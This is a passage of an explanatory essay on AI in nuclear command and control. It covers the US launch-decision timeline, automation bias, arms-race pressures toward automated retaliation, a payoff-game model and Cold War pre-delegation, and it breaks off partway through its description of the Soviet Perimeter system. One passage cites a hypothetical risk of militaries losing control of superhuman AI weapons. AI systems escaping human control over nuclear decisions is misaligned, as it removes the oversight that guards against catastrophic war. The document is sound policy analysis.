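# Delegating military decisions to AI and the place of human judgement in nuclear crises

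## How a nuclear decision is made and where AI enters it

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, procedures and links that a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send orders. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. All nine have shown interest in advanced artificial intelligence (AI) for their armed forces, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2024), though they keep most of their plans for its use in nuclear forces secret. Analysts disagree about whether rivalry will push these states to let machines take over more of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also disagree about how far human judgement, rather than luck or procedure, kept past crises from ending in nuclear war,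 and therefore about what a state would lose by giving up that judgement.

The American procedure is the best documented. The president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons and does not need the agreement of the military or Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space support the president in this role.

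### What counts as AI in this setting

Nuclear command and control systems have used computers since the Cold War. The term AI covers very different kinds of program. One is rule-based automation, in which programmers write the rules and the computer applies them, so the same input always produces the same output and an engineer can trace why. The Soviet Union and the United States both used such programs, and SIPRI lists missile warning and the transmission of launch orders among their uses.

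A machine-learning algorithm finds statistical patterns in a large set of examples and stores them in a model, which can then handle new cases. For tasks like recognising an object in a satellite picture, this works far better than rules written by hand, but individual outputs are much harder to explain. A large language model (LLM) is a machine-learning system that learns from text and can answer questions and reason in words.

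Mishra and Reiner (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that nuclear planners have historically preferred programs whose logic they can follow and verify. But someone has to keep rewriting the rules in these programs as missiles and sensors change.

### From sensor to launch

Planning for a nuclear strike starts years before any crisis. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) reconstructs the process partly from interviews with former officials. Each president keeps or replaces the written guidance on what nuclear weapons should achieve if deterrence fails. The defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff turn that guidance into more detailed instructions. Planners at US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces, then pick targets and match weapons to them, and lawyers check the results against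 the law of armed conflict. The result is a set of ready-made strike options in a "black book" that stays near the president at all times.

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a minute-by-minute timeline of the crisis, starting when Russian missiles leave the ground.

**Detection.** About a minute after launch, infrared satellites detect the missiles' hot exhaust plumes and pass the data to warning crews at STRATCOM, the Pentagon's command centre and NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace warning command. Rule-based software already identifies launches and tracks the missiles. Machine learning could compare a plume with recorded signatures of earlier launches, or detect a failing sensor. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to filter out false missile tracks by speed, shape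 and altitude.

**Assessment.** The crews must report by minute four whether they have no, medium or high confidence that missiles threaten North America. American practice also calls for "dual phenomenology", meaning that the attack assessment uses two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. The ground radars can detect the missiles only from about minute ten.

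AI could combine all these streams into one picture faster than a crew could by comparing screens. But a combined assessment can make it hard to tell which sensor detected what, and the crew can then no longer check one source against the other. Software can also report a launch that never happened (a false positive), as a Soviet satellite system did in 1983, or miss a real one (a false negative). Setting the detection threshold low enough to catch every launch will also produce more false alarms.

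**Intent.** A detected launch might be a test, an accident or an attack, so crews and advisers have to ask whether an attack makes sense. Knight-Boyle reports that the president is more likely to get the call if other intelligence supports the warning or the country is already in a crisis. Software could search intelligence reports for signs of preparation, but judging what those signs mean takes political and military context, which Agahi doubts AI systems have. Developers can train a detection model on test launches, whereas there have been only a handful of nuclear crises from which a model could learn to judge intent. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) notes that this scarcity pushes developers towards LLMs, whose soundness under the pressure of a crisis many experts doubt. A machine's answer seems to deserve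 less trust here than at any other step.

**The conference.** Between minutes four and nine, if confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and dial in whichever advisers they can reach. According to Blair, some advisers fail to join in time, both in exercises and in real events. At minute nine, the STRATCOM commander takes about a minute to brief the president on the threat, the possible responses and their consequences, and to recommend a response. An LLM could draft that briefing.

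**Choosing an option.** The president can pick an option from the black book, do nothing, or ask for a new option. STRATCOM planners can assemble a small new strike fairly quickly, but a large one with new objectives would take longer than a crisis allows, partly because lawyers review new plans too. AI could make the most visible difference at this step. Mishra and Reiner expect military systems that generate and evaluate several courses of action in seconds.

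To order a launch, the president reads out a code from a card called the "biscuit". The code proves who is speaking but does not unlock anything. The Pentagon's command centre then sends the forces a message of roughly 150 characters containing the chosen plan, the launch time and the unlocking codes. Rule-based programs already help to move such messages and keep communication paths open. A learned model is less useful here because the message must arrive unaltered.

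**Execution.** Launch crews compare the codes with their own and turn their keys. A squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five two-person crews, and two crews are enough to launch, so six officers could refuse and the missiles would still launch. A submarine launch reportedly needs four people. Nobody can recall a missile after it leaves. Software helps with targeting and guidance at this stage. The crews know almost nothing about why the order was given. Any human judgement therefore has to come earlier, from the warning crews, the senior officers and the president.

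### How many minutes the leader has

A long-range missile from Russian territory takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast takes about half that. In Blair's timeline, the first warheads land no earlier than minute 27. The time to think is what remains after the other steps.

| Minutes | Land-based missile | Submarine missile |
|---|---|---|
| Flight until first impact | 27 | 15 |
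| Detection, assessment, notification, briefing | 10 | 10 |
| Order, authentication, crews' checks | 5 | 5 |
| Firing the land-based missiles | 5 | 5 |
| Left for the president | 7 | none (5 short) |

The submarine column is rough because it applies Blair's step lengths to a shorter flight. In an apparent massive surprise attack, the officers would probably bring the president in at once, which would shorten the first ten minutes. Other estimates for the land-based case vary. The Congressional Research Service reports "less than 10" minutes, and Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* gives two or three at best.

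Radar confirmation arrives between minutes ten and fifteen, during the seven minutes the president has to deliberate, so a president who decides before it arrives is relying on satellite data alone.

AI could give the president more time to decide. People spend much of the first ten minutes assessing, telephoning and briefing, and software could speed up that work, although it could not make radar detect a missile any sooner. If it halved those ten minutes, the president would have twelve minutes instead of seven. The gain might not last, because an adversary could cancel it by moving submarines closer.

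The deadline exists because of one option, launch on warning, which means firing a retaliatory strike after sensors report an attack but before it lands. American officials usually call it "launch under attack". The idea is as old as the long-range missile. In mid-1959, according to documents at the National Security Archive, the science adviser Jerome Wiesner noted that electronic warning could allow the United States to fire its missiles before Soviet ones destroyed them. Launch on warning is tempting because an enemy knows where missiles in fixed silos are. The command system is vulnerable too.

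Submarines are hard to find, so they give a state second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. In Blair's timeline, American submarines begin firing only at minute 35, after the first Russian warheads have landed. A president who relies on them can wait to see whether the attack is real. A Carter administration critique published by the National Security Archive (2019) conceded that a president could decide in a few minutes but argued that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

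Defenders of prompt launch reply that it is only an option. They argue that a president can always wait, would be unlikely to read an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack, and deters better with both choices available. This describes the president's authority fairly but is less convincing about the pressure to launch, since waiting may mean losing the silo missiles. The short deadline applies only to a warning of incoming attack. A president who considers using nuclear weapons first, or who faces a slowly worsening war, may have days to decide, which gives officers time to ask questions.

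### How Russia and China differ

Russia's procedure involves more senior officials. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes warning terminals that show senior officers the scale of a possible attack and where the warheads would fall. In a surprise attack, the warning would probably also activate Kazbek, a communications network with terminals for the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. According to the chief's account of an October 2025 exercise, reported in the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Showcases Nuclear Capabilities*, the president orders a launch by issuing a code, to which the minister and then the chief each add digits. The account does not make clear whether either man could stop an order by withholding his digits.

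In China, the decision to use nuclear weapons belongs to the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top leadership, and command centres are supposed to receive two separate orders from two military bodies, according to the news outlet The Insider. China long relied on a small force that had to survive a first strike, but it is now building the means to fire before an attack lands. Its warning times are close to those of the United States. Erickson (2025), summarising the Pentagon's latest report on the Chinese military, says that Chinese satellites take about 90 seconds to detect a launch and that an alert takes three to four minutes to reach a command centre.

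In *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, Richter and Tom (2026) argue that China probably does not require two independent kinds of sensor to agree. Their evidence is indirect. Chinese technical papers favour AI-assisted fusion of sensor data and fast reaction, and an earlier survey of 904 Chinese writings on AI found more concern about missed attacks than about false alarms. Richter and Tom concede that outsiders cannot be highly confident about the actual rules, and they consider an automated retaliation system unlikely.

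### Who decides, on paper and in practice

The usual terms for human control come from debates about weapons in general. A human is "in the loop" if the system cannot act until a person approves, as when an American president must read out a code. A human is "on the loop" if the system acts by itself unless a supervising person stops it. An example would be an officer watching a machine that would send the launch message unless he cancelled it. "Out of the loop" means that no person takes part. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* notes that governments have no agreed definitions or limits for AI tools in nuclear operations.

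These terms describe who releases the weapon but leave out most of the chain before release, so the distinction between formal and de facto delegation matters more for AI. Formal delegation gives a subordinate or a machine the authority to act without further approval. In de facto delegation, a human keeps that authority but in practice accepts what the machine reports or recommends.

A president with seven minutes to decide cannot inspect infrared data. He hears "high confidence", a few options and a recommendation. If a learned model produced the confidence level and an LLM drafted the options, the president is still in the loop, but software has determined most of what he bases his decision on. Presidents have always depended on crews, staff and older computers in much this way, but a crew using a learned model may be unable to reconstruct why the model gave its answer.

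The president may not know that AI was involved. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, warns that AI used in ordinary intelligence work, well outside the nuclear system, can shape assessments that reach nuclear decision-makers with no label showing that AI was used. These uses of AI would all count as decision support, which is software that presents assessments or options to a person who makes the decision.

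How much control passes to the machine depends on how people treat its advice. Automation bias is following a machine's advice even when other available evidence shows the advice is wrong. A warning crew that did this would pass a false alarm up the chain as an attack. Shanahan expects time pressure, ambiguity and stress to make such over-trust worse. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right, which would lead a crew to dismiss a real attack as a glitch.

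## Why rivalry could push states to delegate to machines

A government that knows how easily people over-trust machines might still let them make more of its military decisions, because it fears what a rival would gain by doing so first. It would be trying to keep strategic parity, a rough balance in which neither rival believes the other has a decisive military advantage, including in speed of decision. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the usual pattern, in which one country develops a new military AI capability, others feel they must match it quickly, and the hurry tempts everyone to cut corners on testing and oversight. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as already racing to build AI into their conventional and nuclear command systems to gain what the Pentagon calls "decision advantage".

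Letting software launch missiles is a much bigger step than matching a rival's software. Writers who think rivalry could lead states to take that step rely on arguments about speed, the survival of a state's leaders, or the credibility of its threats. These arguments would justify different machines, so a good reply to one may not answer the others.

### Speed

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) set out an argument about speed that starts with conventional war. Sensors send commanders more information than people can absorb, so commanders use AI to make sense of it. This speeds up the fighting, which makes it harder for people to keep up without more AI. Eventually people can no longer assess the battle in time and have to hand decisions over to machines. Long before that, an officer's insistence on checking each recommendation starts to look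 like a weakness.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official from 2022 to 2024, explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) how this could extend to nuclear weapons. A government that fears losing a conventional war before it can make a reasoned decision about nuclear use might adopt launch on warning, or pre-delegation, which means authorising commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. AI could lead to either policy even if it were never used in the nuclear command system.

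To explain why leaders might accept the danger, Hendrycks and colleagues point to the Cold War, when neither superpower wanted the situation it was in but each kept building weapons for fear of falling behind. In their hypothetical example, military leaders estimate a 10 percent chance of losing control of superhuman AI weapons if they automate, and a 99 percent chance of losing a war if they don't. Leaders who see the war as a struggle for existence could then rationally accept a 10 percent risk of human extinction.

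The illustration depends heavily on the 99 percent chance of defeat without automation. If automation removes that danger altogether, the gamble is worth taking when extinction is less than 9.9 times as bad as defeat (0.99 divided by 0.10), and some leaders may well see it that way. If the chance of defeat without automation were only 5 percent, extinction would have to be less than half as bad as defeat, which makes no sense. A state that can still retaliate after an attack has little reason to think that keeping human review makes defeat nearly certain.

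Another gap in the argument is that a rival's quicker decision does not by itself leave a state less time to make its own. In the timeline of an American launch decision, the president's seven minutes depend on how long the missiles fly and how long American officers need to detect, assess and brief. If Russia took one second rather than one hour to decide on an attack, the president would still have seven minutes. A rival's quicker decisions matter when they come with faster missiles, or with a conventional campaign that threatens nuclear forces.

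Faster software could even help the person who makes the final decision. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argued that autonomous systems, used properly, could give decision-makers more time in a crisis, though they also saw ways autonomy could cause accidents. Leaders might not use the extra time to think, however, and the Arms Control Association expects AI-enabled warfare to shorten the time for human judgement.

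### Survival of the leadership

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, made the best-known case for automated retaliation. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), they argue that new weapons are leaving the United States less time to respond to an attack. Soviet bombers needed hours to arrive in the 1950s, and missiles cut that to half an hour or less. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at five times the speed of sound or more, might take six minutes. Stealthy cruise missiles might arrive with hardly any warning. An enemy that believes it can kill the president before an order goes out has less reason to fear retaliation.

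They proposed a system that would detect an attack, decide on a response and direct the forces. The president would approve a set of responses in advance, and software would choose the one that fitted the attack. They saw a precedent in the Soviet Perimeter system, which was built to ensure retaliation if the leadership was dead, but their system would go further because the software's assessment of the attack would determine the response.

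Under the revised proposal, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024), a new president would go through a range of possible first strikes with advisers soon after the election, in peacetime, and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster and show the president the choice made earlier. In automatic mode, it would match incoming weapons to the closest scenario and authorise the chosen response without further human approval. The president could switch to automatic mode during a crisis and tell the adversary so.

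To guard against false alarms, Lowther and McGiffin would have several algorithms of different design do each task and require a person to step in unless they all agreed. The protection this gives depends on whether the algorithms fail for different reasons. If three algorithms each independently misread one harmless event in a hundred, all three will be wrong together once in a million events. If a misleading satellite picture fools all three, they may be wrong together almost as often as one alone. Lowther and McGiffin would also keep the American practice of checking satellites against radar, which helps with this problem. But radar detects long-range missiles only from about ten minutes after launch, and they argue for the system because the United States may not have that long.

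They say their design avoids giving AI decision-making authority, because a president has already chosen every response. This is hard to accept for the automatic mode, which is formal delegation even if the president set the limits beforehand. The software would still judge whether an attack was under way and which scenario it most resembled, and nobody would ask whether an attack made political sense.

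Luke O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, replied to the original article within a month. In *Whither Skynet?* (2019) he argues that most of the new Russian weapons do not cut warning time at all:

- The Avangard glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary long-range missile over a long flight, so leaders would get more warning, although they would know less about where it will land.
- The Poseidon nuclear torpedo can threaten coastal cities and ports but cannot reach STRATCOM's headquarters in Nebraska.
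- Cruise missiles launched from submarines near Washington are a real problem, but one that has existed for decades.

O'Brien thinks Russia built these weapons mainly to get past American missile defences. He also doubts that software could cope with a nuclear crisis. Lowther and McGiffin mention the program that mastered the board game Go, but concede that nuclear conflict offers no repeated games to learn from. O'Brien adds that a Go program always knows where the pieces are, whereas in a crisis an adversary would feed false data to the sensors and might then start destroying them.

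His point about warning time seems right for Avangard but weaker for stealthy cruise missiles, where he shows only that the danger is old. The better objection is that a state can protect its ability to retaliate without relying on a machine. American submarines at sea would survive the loss of Washington. O'Brien suggests sending them out with a "letter of last resort", sealed instructions for a commander whose government has been destroyed. He also mentions mobile command posts and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air. Lowther and McGiffin themselves listed three alternatives to AI in 2019: a sturdier second-strike force with missiles on roads and railways, a policy of striking first on warning of an attack, and placing missiles close to adversaries to push them into negotiations. They wrote that the United States' choice among these was not their primary concern.

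A state that fears a first strike could destroy its ability to retaliate has good reason to arrange retaliation in advance. But that fear gives it little reason to prefer software to a submarine commander, unless it has no submarines likely to survive the strike or does not trust the people who would command them.

### Commitment

Lowther and McGiffin describe a president who switches the system to automatic and announces it. This also draws on an older idea, which Schelling discusses in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. He deals with threats that a state would be foolish to carry out. Nobody doubted that American troops would defend California, but some Frenchmen doubted that the United States would fire missiles at Russia for the sake of France, since Russia would fire back. To make such a threat believable, a state has to show that it would have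 no choice but to carry it out.

Giving up an option can make a threat believable. The economist's standard example is an army that burns the bridge behind it. While the bridge stands, the enemy can advance in the hope that the army will retreat. Once it is gone, the enemy knows that advancing means a fight and has to decide whether to start one. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, tried something similar in words in 1959. He told Averell Harriman, a former American ambassador to Moscow, that if the United States sent tanks to keep its position in Berlin, "our rockets will fly automatically", and his colleagues around the table repeated the word "automatically".

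Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, apply this logic to machines. A human leader who has threatened nuclear war can still reconsider, and the adversary knows it. A computer will carry out its program even if the result is ruinous, unless it has been programmed to weigh the costs. They compare an automated launch system to throwing the steering wheel out of the window in a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The other driver sees this and knows that only they can now swerve. Surveys of British members of parliament and the public in the same study gave this idea some support, though not consistently.

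In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz separate two uses of an automated nuclear launch system. A dead hand built to guarantee retaliation is defensive. The other use is to support aggression. For example, Russia could invade Estonia and threaten nuclear attack if NATO, the Western military alliance, came to Estonia's aid. Such a threat is normally hard to believe, because NATO could retaliate and there is a strong international norm against using nuclear weapons, but automation might make it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz regard this as a danger to prepare for and do not recommend it.

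Schelling had doubts about automatic threats. He thought a responsible government could not keep appearing impulsive forever, and he wanted the United States to rely instead on "a persuasive sequence of threatened responses". He also thought that giving up the choice of whether to respond is sane only if the other side understands exactly what will trigger the response and has control over its own actions. A false alarm meets neither condition, because the adversary has done nothing and so has no action it could stop.

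Anyone can see that a bridge has burned, but Horowitz notes that outsiders cannot directly observe how autonomous a system is. A leader could announce automatic retaliation and secretly keep an off switch. To remove the doubt, the government would have to let its enemy examine its launch system, which any nuclear state seems unlikely to do. Perhaps doubt would be enough to deter an adversary, because testing the claim would bring nuclear war if it were true. Still, the commitment argument better explains why a leader might claim that a machine is in charge than why a leader would actually delegate the decision.

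### Why leaders might refuse

One of Horowitz's main reasons for doubting the more alarming predictions is that leaders generally dislike limiting their own options and want to control escalation themselves, above all the use of nuclear weapons. Schelling treats giving up that control as the source of a threat's power, but for the leader it is a drawback. A president who automates retaliation can no longer wait for radar confirmation, telephone Moscow or settle for a smaller response than the one chosen in peacetime.

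Armed forces have their own reasons for caution. They want weapons that work and test them heavily, and the difficulty of validating AI is a key obstacle to its adoption in the American military. While developing the B-21 bomber, the US Air Force considered and rejected a version that would fly nuclear missions without a crew. General Robin Rand, then head of Air Force Global Strike Command, said in 2016 that he liked "the man in the loop". Horowitz admits that Russia is a large exception, given its work on Poseidon, an uncrewed vehicle that would carry a nuclear warhead.

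The wish for control can also encourage delegation, because an autocrat may trust a machine more than he trusts his officers. American launch crews can in principle refuse an order, and a ruler who fears a coup may see such people as a risk. Horowitz expects autocracies to be more willing to take dangerous chances with AI in their nuclear forces, because automation would leave fewer people able to stop a launch.

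This reluctance is a strong obstacle to formal delegation but a much weaker one to de facto delegation, because the latter can happen without any leader visibly giving up control.

### Confidence in the second strike

Horowitz's central thesis is that the more confident a nuclear state is that it could retaliate after an attack, the less likely it is to use AI in ways that make escalation at machine speed more likely. Automated systems offer speed and endurance but are somewhat less reliable. A state whose submarines would survive an attack has little use for the speed, but one that fears losing everything in the first half hour may accept lower reliability to get it. On this reasoning, North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, should be more tempted than the United States. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, likewise expect automated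 nuclear decisions to appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground.

The idea that secure forces calm both sides also goes back to Schelling. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, he argued for forces that can survive and "do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory" when an alarm sounds. In a passage of *Arms and Influence* reprinted by the blog Isegoria, he writes of "double security". A state whose forces can survive a surprise attack can take a few minutes to check an ambiguous signal. Its enemy, knowing this, has less reason to fear a hasty attack and can wait too.

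Much therefore depends on states' confidence that they could retaliate after a nuclear attack, and AI could undermine that confidence. Drones and image recognition might track the trucks that carry mobile missiles, and undersea sensors might follow submarines. Horowitz doubts that such tracking will soon make a disarming strike practical. An attacker would have to follow every launcher at once, pass on the locations and hit them all before they moved. Small underwater drones have limited power and poor communications, and watching even a known passage would take a huge number of sensors. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligent attacker. They add that even unjustified fears could make states quick to fire in a crisis. AI capabilities are also harder to measure than missile stockpiles, so two governments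 may reach opposite conclusions about who is ahead.

Horowitz's thesis fits some cases better than others. The United States keeps the option of launching on warning even though its submarines can retaliate after an attack. China is moving towards earlier launch as it builds a larger force, although the thesis implies that it should be growing more confident and patient. Neither case refutes the thesis, since launching on warning does not require AI. But both suggest that a government will be patient only if it believes that its missiles will survive an attack and that its leaders, or somebody else with authority, will survive to give the order.

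### Over-trust and under-trust

Confidence in the machine changes too, and Horowitz describes three stages in the life of a technology. In the first, people expect more of it than it can deliver, and automation bias is most likely. He cites the American Patriot air-defence batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, when crews trusted the system's identification of targets too much. An early-warning crew in this stage might pass on a false alarm because the software reported it.

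Disappointment then produces a "trust gap", in which the technology has become better than its reputation. Union generals in the American Civil War stuck with muzzle-loading rifles although faster breech-loaders were available. In a nuclear setting, a crew at this stage might ignore software that had correctly identified a warning as false. The last stage is calibration, when people learn from experience how much to expect of the technology. Horowitz thinks a small trust gap could be useful in missile warning, because a crew with some doubts is less likely to accept an error.

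Rivalry matters most in the first stage. According to Horowitz, the greatest danger comes when enthusiasm is strong enough to get an algorithm deployed but researchers have not yet solved its safety problems. Cautious militaries would not deploy it if progress were slow, and researchers might fix its faults before deployment if progress were very fast. At a pace between these, a state that fears falling behind has a reason to deploy the algorithm before its faults are fixed.

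It is less clear that nuclear forces would ever reach the last stage. People learn how far to trust a navigation app by using it every day and finding out when it is wrong. Developers have no record of real nuclear attacks to check a warning algorithm against, so they have to rely on simulated ones. A crew could work with such a system for years and learn only that it behaves well when there is no attack.

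### A game with two rivals

A simple game shows how speed and second-strike confidence interact. Two rival states each choose whether to keep human review of nuclear decisions or automate them. The payoffs below are illustrative. Higher numbers are better, and the first number in each cell is state A's payoff.

In the first version, neither state is sure that its forces would survive an attack.

| Insecure forces | B keeps review | B automates |
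|---|---|---|
| **A keeps review** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A automates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by automating whether B keeps review (4 instead of 3) or automates (2 instead of 1). Automating is therefore A's dominant choice, and the same holds for B. Both automate and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had kept review. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it matches a fictional scenario by Hendrycks and colleagues in which military leaders would like every country to automate less but don't trust their adversaries to hold back.

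In the second version, both states are confident that they could retaliate after any attack.

| Secure forces | B keeps review | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps review** | 4, 4 | 2, 3 |
| **A automates** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

Now A does better by keeping review whatever the other state does (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 1), because being faster gains it little and automating adds a risk of accidental war. Both states therefore keep review without an agreement or trust.

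The two tables differ in two quantities. The first, *s*, is what a state gains, and its rival loses, when the state is faster. The second, *a*, is the expected loss to each state from the accidents that one automated side adds. Automating changes a state's payoff by *s* − *a*, whatever the rival does, so a state automates when *s* is larger than *a*. If both automate, the speed advantages cancel out and each is worse off by 2*a* than if neither had. The first table has *s* = 1.5 and *a* = 0.5, and the second has *s* = 0.5 and *a* = 1.5. Secure forces reduce the incentive to automate mainly by making *s* small.

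The game also assumes that a machine makes accidents more likely than a human crew would. But tired or badly trained people also make mistakes, and if software were more reliable than the crew it replaced, *a* would be negative and even a secure state would gain by automating. Much of the disagreement over AI in nuclear command is in effect about the sign and size of *a*, which nobody has measured.

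Real rivals may also be in different positions. If A is secure and B is not, A keeps review and B automates. A then gets 2 in its own table, instead of the 4 it could get if B also felt secure. The United States could thus keep people in charge of its own weapons and still face danger from an automated North Korean force. It would therefore have an interest in North Korea feeling secure, which conflicts with its military's plans to destroy enemy missiles before launch.

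Rivals also face each other for decades, which can sustain restraint even when their forces are insecure. Suppose each state keeps human review as long as the other does, and automates forever once the other has automated. A state that automates first gets a payoff of 4 in that round and 2 in every later round, while each state gets 3 every round if both keep review. With these payoffs, a state does at least as well by keeping review if it values each round at least half as much as the one before. But each state has to notice when the other automates, and software is easy to hide.

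Theory of this kind can show what a government has reason to do under stated assumptions, but not how it will act, because it treats a state as a single careful decision-maker and leaves out habit, panic, budgets and quarrels between military services. It also cannot show which of the two tables leaders in Moscow, Beijing or Pyongyang believe describes their situation. Horowitz says the evidence to settle the matter does not yet exist, and calls the link between secure forces and restraint an empirical question for the coming years.

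## What nuclear states delegated during the Cold War

Leaders on both sides of the Cold War feared an attack that would kill them before they could order a reply. American presidents therefore gave a few senior commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for passing on the authority to retaliate. The KGB also used a computer model to score how far the Soviet Union was falling behind the United States. These three cases show how much control frightened leaders were willing to give up, but not how leaders would treat modern AI, because the computers involved followed fixed rules.

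### Advance authority for American commanders

In the mid-1950s, President Dwight Eisenhower approved instructions for using nuclear weapons in the air defence of American territory, and he soon came to support wider ones. Wellerstein (2020), in *“Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons” (Draft)*, summarises a draft from February 1957 that covered attacks almost anywhere. Under the draft, a commander could use nuclear weapons if he could not get a decision from the president or judged that there was no time for one. He could not use them against a minor attack, and he had to limit their size and number to what was necessary.

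Eisenhower approved the authorisation in May 1957 and then spent more than two years on the detailed instructions. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes how he tightened the wording so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". In June 1958 he objected that delegating to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", though he accepted that speed might require more delegation. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, worried that allied governments would find out and try to restrict American weapons or expel American forces. Eisenhower relied on secrecy. Only six or seven top commanders would read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else.

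A commander's freedom to act depended on the kind of attack. The National Security Archive sets out the rules that a White House memorandum summarised for President Lyndon Johnson in September 1964.

| Situation | What a senior commander could do |
|---|---|
| Bombers approaching, or submarines about to fire | Use nuclear weapons in the upper atmosphere or at sea without consulting the president |
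| Soviet attack on American forces abroad | Try to reach the president. Failing that, or to avert a catastrophic defeat, use nuclear weapons on the attacking forces but not on Soviet territory |
| Soviet strategic attack on the United States | Try to reach the president. Failing that, Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, orders an attack on Soviet territory |

Presidents delegated most freely where minutes mattered and a mistake would do the least harm. Eisenhower considered advance authority to hit military targets far from civilians "a very much less serious matter". Presidents were stricter about retaliation against the Soviet Union. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* required Strategic Air Command to authenticate the attack and find that it could not reach the Joint Chiefs of Staff before retaliating. The department's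 *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required Atlantic Command to alert its aircrews that they might be recalled before reaching the target area, so a president who regained contact could still turn the aircraft back.

The rules for forces abroad did not clearly distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks, so the American commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first if Soviet-led armies had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks. Burr thinks Eisenhower tolerated the risk because he believed Soviet leaders would not choose to destroy themselves.

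Johnson approved updated instructions, code-named "Furtherance", in March 1964. During that year's election campaign he denied that any such authority existed, and he never corrected the record. If a nuclear weapon exploded on American soil and nobody could reach the president or a successor, the instructions allowed commanders to attack every country allied with Moscow or Beijing except Yugoslavia (National Security Archive, 2018). By this time the main American war plan allowed a president to attack the Soviet Union without attacking China, since the two had fallen out, but the emergency instructions did not include this option until 1968.

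In October of that year Clark Clifford, the defense secretary, asked Johnson to change these orders. Under his proposal, commanders would respond against one country rather than both, could keep the response limited, and would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, said of the old orders, "This was dangerous" (National Security Archive, *Notes of the President's Meeting*, 1968). Johnson approved the changes the next day. Under the old orders, even an accidental strike could have set off the full response (Burr, *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, 2012).

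This episode counts against the American dead hand proposal, under which a president would choose responses in peacetime for software to carry out. Johnson's advisers knew Moscow and Beijing had split, yet they left the wrong response on file for four years. Software would have carried out those orders without the hesitation a general might have felt about destroying China for something the Soviet Union had done.

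Burr says the public record does not show whether any advance authority survives. In 1998, unnamed sources told the Los Angeles Times that some elements of it still existed (*Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*).

### Perimeter

Soviet leaders kept much tighter control of their weapons. The best American account is a secret review, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990). It estimates that at most three political leaders could authorise nuclear use in the early 1980s, and that only the general secretary could do so when time was shortest. Missiles needed unlocking codes that only the top leaders could release, so if those leaders did not act, the missiles would probably have stayed in their silos.

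The Soviet leaders were also old and sick. Three general secretaries died between November 1982 and March 1985. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff, repeatedly questioned in print whether the leadership could decide in time, and the Board suspected that he was hinting at advance authority for his own staff. A Soviet general recalled that when Leonid Brezhnev was asked to push a button in a 1972 exercise, he "trembled" and asked whether it was definitely an exercise, according to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009).

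The time for a decision also seemed to be shrinking. By 1983, new radars and satellites had increased Soviet warning time for an attack by American land-based missiles to about 30 minutes. Then NATO began to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet planners calculated that Moscow would have about eight minutes' warning of these. They assumed the missile had a range of 2,500 kilometres, but its actual range was 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow.

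Perimeter was meant to make retaliation possible even if the leaders were dead. Putting together the descriptions by Schwartz and Horowitz and by Horowitz, it would have worked roughly like this once someone had switched it on:

1. Radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors looked for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
2. If they detected one, the system checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership or the General Staff.
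3. If it could not, it transferred launch authority to a relatively junior officer in a protected bunker.
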